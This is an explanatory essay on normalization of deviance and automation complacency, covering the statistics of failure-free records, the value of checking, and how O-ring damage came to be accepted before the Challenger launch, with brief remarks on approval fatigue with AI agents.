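# Normalization of Deviance and Complacency in People Who Oversee Reliable Automation

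## What the two ideas say and where they came from

Normalization of deviance and automation complacency are two explanations of why people who oversee a reliable system start to monitor it less well. Normalization of deviance comes from sociology and is about organizations. Automation complacency comes from aviation psychology and is about individuals, usually someone monitoring a panel or screen. Writers on safety often conflate the two, partly because both can occur in the same office.

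Suppose a bookkeeper's firm buys software that reads invoices and enters the amounts. For the first month she compares every entry with the paper invoice and finds no errors. By spring she is comparing one in ten, and a year later she looks at the paper only when a supplier complains, though nobody told her to check less. If the software then misplaces a decimal point, the firm will probably pay the wrong amount.

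The bookkeeper is the *overseer*, the person or organization responsible for noticing and stopping a system's errors. The year of correct entries is a *clean record*, a run of uses with no observed serious failure. Once she stops checking the paper, the record stays clean even if the software makes mistakes, because she no longer sees them.

So far this is automation complacency. The firm's rule still calls for a check on every invoice, and she would defend the rule if asked, but her attention is elsewhere. Suppose the software also gets dates wrong now and then. The office treats the first wrong date as a fault, and someone rings the vendor, but no payment goes astray. After the fifth, the office agrees that dates don't much matter, and after the twentieth, the training notes for new staff list wrong dates as normal for the software. This is normalization of deviance, because the office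 has changed what it counts as an error, even though everyone may be checking as hard as ever.

### A standard that moves

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It is the process by which an organization gradually accepts signs of danger that its own standard once ruled out. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) summarizes the case behind the term. NASA, the American space agency, accepted one anomaly in the rubber seals of the shuttle's boosters, then accepted more, until flying with damaged seals was routine. An *anomaly* is an observation that departs from what the design or standard allows, whether or not harm follows. Only harmless anomalies can become normal, because an organization would not come to accept one that destroyed the vehicle the first time it appeared.

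Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts that she chose Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct because the presidential commission on the accident had identified rule violations. She picked the three most controversial for close study. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the supposed violations complied with NASA's own rules, and she abandoned her hypothesis of misconduct. Outsiders called the actions deviant after the accident, but the people who took them had regarded them as correct procedure. The journalist Jerry Useem, in a passage that University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance* reproduces, stresses that those people really believed nothing was wrong.

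Popular writing uses the phrase "normalization of deviance" more loosely. Schneier on Security's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (2016) applies it to a Gulfstream jet that crashed on takeoff in 2014 after its pilots had ignored checklists and warning signs. It defines the phrase as insiders far exceeding their own safety rules without seeing this as deviant. That definition fits the pilots better than it fits Vaughan's engineers, whose paperwork was in order and whose rules had changed along with their practice. An internal audit for rule-breaking could have caught the pilots, but it would have passed the engineers.

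Even in its strict form, the idea does not easily separate an organization that sensibly relaxes a tolerance it has learned was too tight from one that is drifting toward an accident, because both go through much the same steps. Some departures from plan also keep a system running. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability, although training, procedures and automation would rarely work without it. A relaxed standard therefore proves little by itself. The useful test is whether the organization had some reason for relaxing it other than that nothing bad had happened yet. That test is hard to apply fairly for someone who already knows the outcome, as Vaughan did. In *four questions for diane vaughan*, an interview with Stoltz (2018), she described the Challenger study as a retrospective analysis built on archives,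 investigators' transcripts and her own interviews.

### Attention that drops

The other idea, complacency, began as a label in a filing system. In April 1976 NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) wrote that the system took in 1,464 reports in its first three months. They warned that growing automation had brought human problems whose potential for harm "may not be fully understood". One report described a five-minute failure of radar processing at the Miami control center. The controllers' screens went on showing an apparently normal picture, with nothing to indicate that it was out of date, so paying more attention to the screen would not have helped them much.

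Analysts needed categories for such reports, and the system's 1976 coding manual included complacency as one. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) gives the manual's definition as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The definition combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a behavior (non-vigilance) and a judgment (that the assumption was unjustified). An analyst reading a pilot's account can sometimes see the behavior but has to guess at the feeling, and will find it much easier to judge the assumption unjustified once something has gone wrong.

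Earl Wiener, an American human-factors researcher, wrote a 1981 seminar paper whose title asked whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. He defined it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Prinzel recounts that Wiener proposed studying complacency to develop countermeasures, because the word kept appearing in incident reports and accident analyses. Researchers had begun experiments by the end of the decade. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, attributes to the same paper the view that experience, training and knowledge, which ought to prevent accidents, all contribute to complacency. If that is right, more training, the usual remedy, may make complacency worse. The concept would also be suspiciously hard to refute, since investigators can already blame a novice's mistake on inexperience and could then blame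 an expert's on experience.

SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, reports the objection that the word lacks a precise definition and creates an illusion of understanding. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki complained in 2000, in a passage that Aerossurance quotes, that calling behavior complacent blames the operator for what may be poor system design. People also apply the label broadly. In May 2015 a British track crew had a *near miss*, an event that could have ended in serious harm and did not, partly by luck. They had walked back along a line open to trains that morning without trouble, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. All of them agreed that complacency was a factor, though they had no automation to trust and only one earlier safe walk to rely on.

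Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered a way out in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They dropped the feeling and kept three things that a researcher can check:

- A person is monitoring an automated system.
- The person monitors it less often than some standard or optimal rate.
- The shortfall has a visible effect on how the whole system performs, usually a failure that the person misses or catches late.

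*Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs, so that the overseer misses its failures or reacts to them late. Researchers usually measure the effect by the *detection rate*, the share of the system's failures that the overseer catches.

Most of the argument since has been about the middle condition. Applying it requires knowing how often a sensible overseer would check, and for most real jobs nobody has worked that out. A low rate of checking may be right for a system that almost never fails. Researchers use the term *calibrated trust* for trust that matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand, and an overseer with calibrated trust in a very good system will look idle much of the time. The last condition is also hard to test. As long as the invoice software makes no errors, the bookkeeper's neglect has no effect on performance, so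 nobody can measure her complacency until the software fails or someone plants an error to see whether she catches it.

### Automation bias and boredom

*Automation bias* is easy to mistake for complacency, but it concerns what someone does with a system's output rather than how much they look at the system. It means relying on an automated aid's advice, or on the absence of any, instead of looking for information oneself. Suppose invoice software flags suspicious bills, and a bookkeeper pays every bill it doesn't flag. She may be looking at the screen all day, but her mistake is treating the absence of a flag as a finding that the bill is fine.

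Real accidents are seldom this easy to classify. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after takeoff from Detroit, killing 154 people and leaving one survivor. The flaps and slats were not set for takeoff. Federal investigators attributed the crash to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, and cited the takeoff warning system's failure to sound as a contributing factor. Prinzel presents this as complacent reliance on automation. It could equally be automation bias, if the pilots took the silence to mean that all was well, or simple forgetting. The unused checklist and silent alarm are consistent with all three explanations, which is a good reason to study them in experiments.

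Boredom on a long watch is a separate problem. Norman Mackworth's studies from the 1940s, published in 1950, established that people get worse at watching for rare signals as a session goes on. This decline depends on the time since the watch began and can happen to someone with no opinion about the machine, whereas complacency depends on what the person has come to expect of it. A rest should help a bored watcher, but a complacent one would presumably come back just as trusting. Parasuraman and two colleagues also argued in 1993 that complacency appears mainly when a person has several jobs to do at once, as in a cockpit. On that account, the overseer is busy and has stopped putting effort into the one task that seems not to need it.

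### Bainbridge's ironies

Both monitoring problems matter more if the person on watch has a lot to do when the automation fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this is the case. Her paper is mostly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. In her account, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

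Taking over from automation requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may control it like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in seconds has no time for this, and the plant is probably behaving strangely then and needs more skill than usual.

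Bainbridge cited Mackworth's claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Bainbridge argued that the operator won't notice if the automatics have been "operating acceptably for a long period". Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. She also thought it was impossible for a person to check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer decides faster and on more factors than the person can follow.

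Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. Her argument is strong and has held up well as a description of the job, but it is weaker as evidence about complacency. She ran no experiment, and she cited no study for her sentence about automation that has run acceptably for a long time. She also mentioned a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Those operators wanted to control the process themselves and had not settled into passive trust in the automation.

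### The claim in three parts

Together, these ideas lead to a three-part prediction about how a long period of reliable operation affects the people overseeing it. Prinzel describes one likely mechanism, in which trust in a machine drops after a malfunction, then recovers and keeps growing as long as the machine doesn't malfunction again.

1. Overseers check less as a clean record grows.
2. They reinterpret anomalies, so that an observation that would once have stopped work becomes an ordinary feature of the system.
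3. They go further in both directions than the evidence warrants.

People who check a reliable system less often are not necessarily making a mistake, because checking takes time and a good record is some evidence of a good system. The criticism is that they reduce their checking more than the record justifies. This is the hardest part to establish because it requires an independent estimate of how much trust the record supports. A related prediction is the *first-failure effect*, the tendency to miss an automated system's first failure more often than later ones. If the effect is real, a clean record is most misleading just before the first failure.

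The bookkeeper's position is becoming common. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or editing files, to carry out a task. Many agents show a person a *permission prompt*, a request for approval, before they act. *Approval fatigue* is declining attention to those prompts after many routine approvals. It looks like complacency, but repetition alone might produce it even in someone who does not trust the agent.

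Statistics can measure how much safety a clean record demonstrates. Accident investigators can use an organization's own documents to trace how its standard shifted. Experiments on near misses and on monitoring can test whether a good record by itself makes people relax. Studies of automation in daily use, including records of what people approve for AI agents, can show whether the effects found in the laboratory also occur in real work. Trials of countermeasures can test whether addressing the supposed cause changes how many failures people catch.

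## What a record without failures can prove

A clean record cannot show that a system never fails, but it can rule out high failure rates. Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, whatever happened on earlier uses. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n uses in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck that would occur 5% of the time, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the record is the p that solves

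(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out a disaster rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

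In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked on a different problem, how likely an event is on the next trial. He started by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Each use without a failure makes the high values less plausible, and after n such uses the average of p is 1/(n + 2). This result, called the rule of succession, equals the failure rate you would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

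Laplace's figure, 1/(n + 2), is about a third of 3/n because it is the average across the plausible range, while 3/n marks the top. His starting assumption does not explain the difference. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reports that the same assumption leads to a 95% upper limit of 3/(n + 1), which is almost identical to 3/n.

The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before the Challenger accident, and another 87 times between Challenger and the loss of Columbia.

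| Clean uses | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | 1/(n + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| 87 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.0003% |

The 24 clean flights were compatible with losing a shuttle on about 12% of flights. If the true loss rate had been 1 in 25, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 clean flights. NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, and demonstrating that from flights alone would have taken about 300,000 clean ones. The record was consistent with their estimate but gave it almost no support, so any good reason to believe it had to come from engineering.

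Evidence from outside the record can legitimately change the estimated failure rate. Laplace's assumption puts half the probability on failure rates above 50%, which is absurd for most machines in service. Winkler and colleagues considered a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the reaction rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the old agent. When they analyzed the same 167 patients with the old agent's rate as their starting guess, the expected risk for the next patient was 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

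### What the formulas assume

Both formulas are valid only if the uses are independent of each other, the system and conditions stay the same, and the overseer sees every failure.

Tests can easily fail to be independent. A thousand invoices from one supplier in one format are closer to a single test repeated than to a thousand tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who suspects that failures come in clusters, so that a long run without failures could mean either a reliable system or a spell of easy conditions. Unless this assessor starts out confident enough, further clean tests eventually lower confidence in the system. In some scenarios a few failures would be more reassuring than none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing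 Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports a similar result for a self-driving car's safety monitor, with confidence rising at first and then falling toward zero. Both papers compute the worst case over all the beliefs an assessor could reasonably hold, so they show that a longer clean record is not always stronger evidence, but not that every clean record will mislead.

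Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free uses restarts from zero after an update, because the system has changed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a bug fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software. Confidence in the fix has to come from running the repaired software for a long time.

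A record from an old task is still useful evidence when the task changes, but it can count for much less, even when the change looks favorable. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that stays in the same city and moves from winter to summer driving. Difficult scenarios made up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so they assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. Under their cautious method, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios still counted for only as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Someone who moves an AI agent from fixing typos to managing a database usually has no comparable figures for the two jobs, and so has less reason to apply the old record to the new job.

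A system that behaves differently when tested is a harder problem, because more testing does not help. If an engine's software detects an emissions test and makes the engine run cleaner during it, ten thousand passed tests show very little about the engine's emissions on the road. The 3/n bound is still correct, but only for the failure rate during tests.

### Records too short for the claim

Some requirements are so strict that no feasible record could demonstrate them, even if every assumption held. Civil aviation asks for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate could conclude from t₀ hours of clean running. The chance of surviving a further t hours is

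t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

They then calculated what someone would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to start with a belief of 46%, which the test raised by four percentage points.

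A developer's good track record is not enough proof either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Laplace's rule again gives the expected chance that it succeeds next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the next product still has a one in seven chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because it treats each new product as similar to the earlier ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

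Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a single failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Testing remains impractical even if bugs are fixed along the way, because the common bugs surface early and the remaining ones are rare. Extrapolating from data on six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A system that receives one input a month, and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 days of testing, but flight controls take ten or more inputs every second.

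*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars by test driving would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive at least about 300 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than the average American driver.

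### Claiming less

Later researchers using Bayesian statistics, which combines a starting belief with new evidence, have mostly accepted this arithmetic and looked for more modest claims that a record can support. In a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. By then, faster computers had made enormous simulated tests practical, and the main doubt had shifted to whether the program that marks each test result as right or wrong is trustworthy.

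A record without failures can support a modest claim about a limited period ahead. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new type of aircraft. Flight tests might amount to a thousand flights, far too few to support a claim about the hundreds of millions the type may eventually make. Together with evidence from the development process, they may be enough to support a claim about the first six months of operation with a small fleet. Those six months then become part of the record that supports a claim about the next six.

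*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much confidence an accident-free record can support. An assessor who starts out 92% sure that a vehicle has no design fault that could cause an accident can be 95% sure that it will run without one for five times as long as it already has. If new vehicles join the fleet at a steady rate, exposure grows faster, so a year without accidents supports that confidence for roughly the next year and a half instead of five years. To be 95% sure over a hundred times the past operation, the assessor must already be about 95% sure at the start that there is no such fault, and the record adds almost nothing.

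The starting belief can also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, considered a regulator who is 99% sure that a system's chance of failure is at most one in a billion per use, and who thinks it could be as high as one in a thousand if the safety case is mistaken. The worst-case risk on the next use is then about

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

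or 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the official figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the safety case, so tightening the official claim further would make no practical difference.

These methods are sound, and cautious deployment seems clearly better than waiting for proof that can't be obtained. But their results depend mostly on the starting belief, which has to come from design reviews, independent verification or experience with similar systems. An overseer who feels 92% sure because nothing has gone wrong yet, and then enters the same clean record into the formula, has counted that record twice.

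### How weak checking flatters a record

All of these calculations take the number of failures as known. That is reasonable for shuttles, because everyone notices when one is lost. Less obvious failures, like the bookkeeper's wrong payments, enter the record only if someone catches them.

Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. Reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful ones log 40. The next year the system again takes 50 harmful actions in 10,000, but the reviewers have grown tired or trusting and catch only 10%, so they log 5. The drop from 40 to 5 makes the system look eight times safer, even though the number of harmful actions that get through has risen from 10 to 45.

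A manager who looks only at the log now seems to have a good reason to cut checking again, and each cut would make the record look even better. A decision rule that looks reasonable can therefore make mild complacency worse, even when no one ignores the data.

A low catch rate also makes a spotless log weaker evidence. If reviewers catch a fraction c of failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/(c × n) instead of 3/n. If they catch one failure in ten, 10,000 actions with no logged harm provide only as much evidence as 1,000 fully checked actions. An organization would have to estimate c separately from the log, for example by carefully re-reviewing actions that the first reviewers passed. In the example above, this second review would find about one harmful action per thousand in the first year and four or five per thousand in the second.

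Missing detail can also make a record look better than it should. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard, and some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad compared what an assessor could conclude with and without knowing the type of failure. Knowing the type made no difference when the log contained no failures. After a single failure, the analysis that ignored the type could require about a thousand times less failure-free operation to restore confidence than the analysis that used it. When they used the type but made weaker starting assumptions, they found that no amount of failure-free operation would be enough.

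### When checking less is justified

None of this means that an overseer should check everything forever. A check is worth making when

(chance of harm) × (chance that the check catches it) × (loss) > (cost of the check).

Neville Moray has argued on similar grounds that monitoring a reliable machine less often can be rational. Suppose a system has completed 1,000 actions without harm, and a check costs $2 and catches 80% of harmful actions. The chance of harm on the next action is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, by Laplace's rule, and the upper bound is 0.3% by the rule of three.

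| Loss from a harmful action | Value of a check using 1/(n + 2) | Value of a check using 3/n | Decision at $2 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $7.98 | $24.00 | Check |
| $500 | $0.40 | $1.20 | Don't check |

The two estimates lead to the same decision in both cases. They lead to different decisions only for losses between roughly $830 and $2,500. They also give different points at which to stop checking. With $10,000 at stake, Laplace's rule supports checking until the record reaches about 4,000 clean actions, and the rule of three supports it until 12,000.

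For a decision about the next action, the average is generally a better choice than an upper bound. Winkler and colleagues give an example from the family of one coauthor, Smith, whose newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three as an upper bound on the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using the average, together with what experts knew about the test, gave 5.3%. The upper bound was meant to be cautious, but it made the illness look less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that pessimism compounds when someone combines several such bounds, so comparisons based on them can become incoherent. An upper bound makes more sense for an overseer who has to guarantee a limit or who could not absorb the loss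 even once.

The checking rule can mislead an organization whose checks have been poor. Suppose the people who reviewed those 1,000 clean actions catch only 10% of harmful ones. The upper bound on the chance of harm is then 3%, not 0.3%. With $500 at stake, one more review of the same quality is worth at most

0.03 × 0.10 × $500 = $1.50,

so paying $2 for it is a waste. A review that caught 80% would be worth up to $12. The organization would be right to conclude that its present checks don't pay, and could easily go on to conclude, wrongly, that the system doesn't need checking.

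The rule also counts only the losses a check prevents on the action being checked, not what the overseer learns about the system. To save time, the bookkeeper would probably do better to check every large invoice and a random sample of the small ones than to check one entry in ten regardless of the amount. After the vendor updates her invoice software, she would do better to go back to checking nearly everything for a while.

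## How O-ring damage became acceptable before Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, found that hot gas had leaked through a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster rocket. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the booster program. The commission's report reproduces years of memos, test results and testimony about joints of that type, which show how NASA and Thiokol came to accept damage that neither had expected to see.

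### The joint and its two seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, ran around the booster at every joint, and putty filled the gap in the insulation on the inside. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty outward, compressing the air behind it and forcing the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts. If the primary ring failed to seal, the backup was supposed to seal the joint in the same way. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings.

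In 1977, engineers tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but it opened by up to 0.052 inches. An open joint squeezes the rings less, and the backup ring could lose contact with the metal entirely. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged and drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

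In 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that its total failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that it did not know whether the backup ring would seal once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure.

### What each flight changed

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, when it eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty had focused the gas into a jet. Nobody raised the erosion at any level of the next mission's readiness review, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system in 1982. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint, the type of joint that later failed on Challenger. Because the worst case came first and the shuttle landed safely, engineers could truthfully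 describe all later erosion in those joints as within their experience.

Tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the backup ring, and that December they removed the "R" from the joint's rating. NASA's rules required a system like this to survive a single failure, so in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, the agency approved a waiver that accepted a joint with one dependable seal. Several managers still assumed that the joint had two. They thought the backup would fail only if the dimensions of the parts all erred in the wrong direction, a condition that appears in neither the official listing nor the waiver. Some Thiokol and Marshall documents still carried the old rating long afterwards.

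In February 1984, on the tenth mission, gas eroded a primary ring in a field joint and another in a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. It calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed. On that basis NASA's top-level review approved the next launch, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". NASA had previously expected no erosion and now permitted it up to a calculated limit.

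NASA and Thiokol also had a good idea of why erosion was becoming more common. Before each mission, technicians checked the seals by pumping gas between the two rings. They had raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty. At the nozzle joints, the share of missions with erosion or leakage past a ring rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure increased. Thiokol and NASA accepted this to be sure that the primary ring was in a position to seal. The trade was defensible, but it meant they now expected damaged rings and were less likely to treat one as a warning.

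The launch of January 24, 1985 was the coldest so far, with the rings at 53°F. Soot had passed the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat had reached a backup ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, testified that the grease between the rings was black as coal. This worried him more than erosion by a jet of gas, because gas that gets past a ring before the ring has sealed removes rubber much faster. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made such leakage more likely and that the same thing could happen on the next flight. It concluded that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Its analysis filled 18 pages at one level of review, but was reduced to a single chart that didn't mention temperature by the time it reached the top level.

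Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight the joint opened within a fraction of a second of ignition.

In April 1985, a nozzle joint suffered the most serious damage seen before the accident. Thiokol discovered it in June, when it took the joint apart. The primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and then eroded the backup ring, which held. Engineers concluded that the leak check on that joint had missed a bad ring because it used only 100 pounds per square inch, so they raised the pressure to 200.

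Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a "launch constraint", and then waived it for six consecutive missions before Challenger. According to his testimony, the constraint required him to show at each review that the latest damage was still within past experience and that the earlier analysis still held, although the name suggests a ban on flying until the problem is fixed. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the stronger leak check. That check could catch a ring that was faulty before launch, but not a sound ring that cold had made too stiff to keep its seal as the metal moved.

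In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problem reports. Thiokol's Brian Russell asked for the O-ring reports to be closed, although the redesign was unfinished. When asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, five days before the launch, Marshall staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error. Because of that entry, the constraint did not come up as an open item in Challenger's readiness review.

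### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan's book on the launch decision breaks this history into a cycle of five steps:

1. A signal of potential danger appears.
2. The organization officially acknowledges it.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. The organization officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

None of these steps is careless, and an organization that skipped the second or third would be worse run. The trouble came when the cycle repeated. After a safe landing, engineers compared the next damage with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original expectation of no damage. Mulloy's procedure for the launch constraint made that comparison official practice. Any eroded ring was a failure under the original design, but it now passed if it looked no worse than one from an earlier safe flight.

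The people inside the cycle did not notice how far the standard had moved. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, attributes this partly to the kind of evidence they received. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by several without it. The cold launch of 1985 was a weak signal, because engineers had no proof that temperature had caused the damage and thought such a cold spell was unlikely to recur. Other signals became routine. After the leak check changed, engineers expected erosion, so finding it seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

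Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three causes that worked together. One was the culture of the work group, the managers and engineers directly responsible for the boosters. They all came to believe that the joint was safe, and each landing strengthened that belief. The shuttle returned from every mission with something out of order, so an anomaly alone did not alarm anyone.

Another cause was what she calls the culture of production. NASA had promoted the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself by flying often, and it declared the shuttle "operational" after four flights. Engineers could still stop a launch for a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct. But they could not hold up the schedule to investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, and NASA's technical tradition required them to support their concerns with numbers. The paperwork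 also reassured them, because people who had followed every procedure felt they had done everything they could for safety.

The last cause, structural secrecy, is the loss of information as it moves through an organization, without anyone intending to hide it. The 18 pages that became one chart are an example. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, described another in his testimony to the Rogers Commission. The booster project had stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no anomaly reports on it, and the erosion didn't appear in the system his office used to track problems.

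Vaughan goes further and writes that everyone at NASA knew about the problem and its history. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony. John Young, the chief astronaut, wrote of "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known that the joint lacked a dependable backup. Both men made these statements after the accident, when it was safer to say they hadn't known. Vaughan's underlying point, that knowing the facts was not enough, has better support. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every previous case of erosion and still concluded that it was safe to fly.

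### The night before the launch

On January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall to around 20°F overnight. That evening, 34 people at three sites joined a teleconference. Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. This was the first time the company had advised against a launch the day before it was scheduled.

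Marshall's managers challenged the weak points in Thiokol's case. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Two laboratory tests suggested that a ring would work at 30°F. Thiokol had used some of the same charts to justify earlier launches. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule at the last minute, after 24 successful flights, and that the shuttle might not fly until April.

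Thiokol's team asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they realized nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

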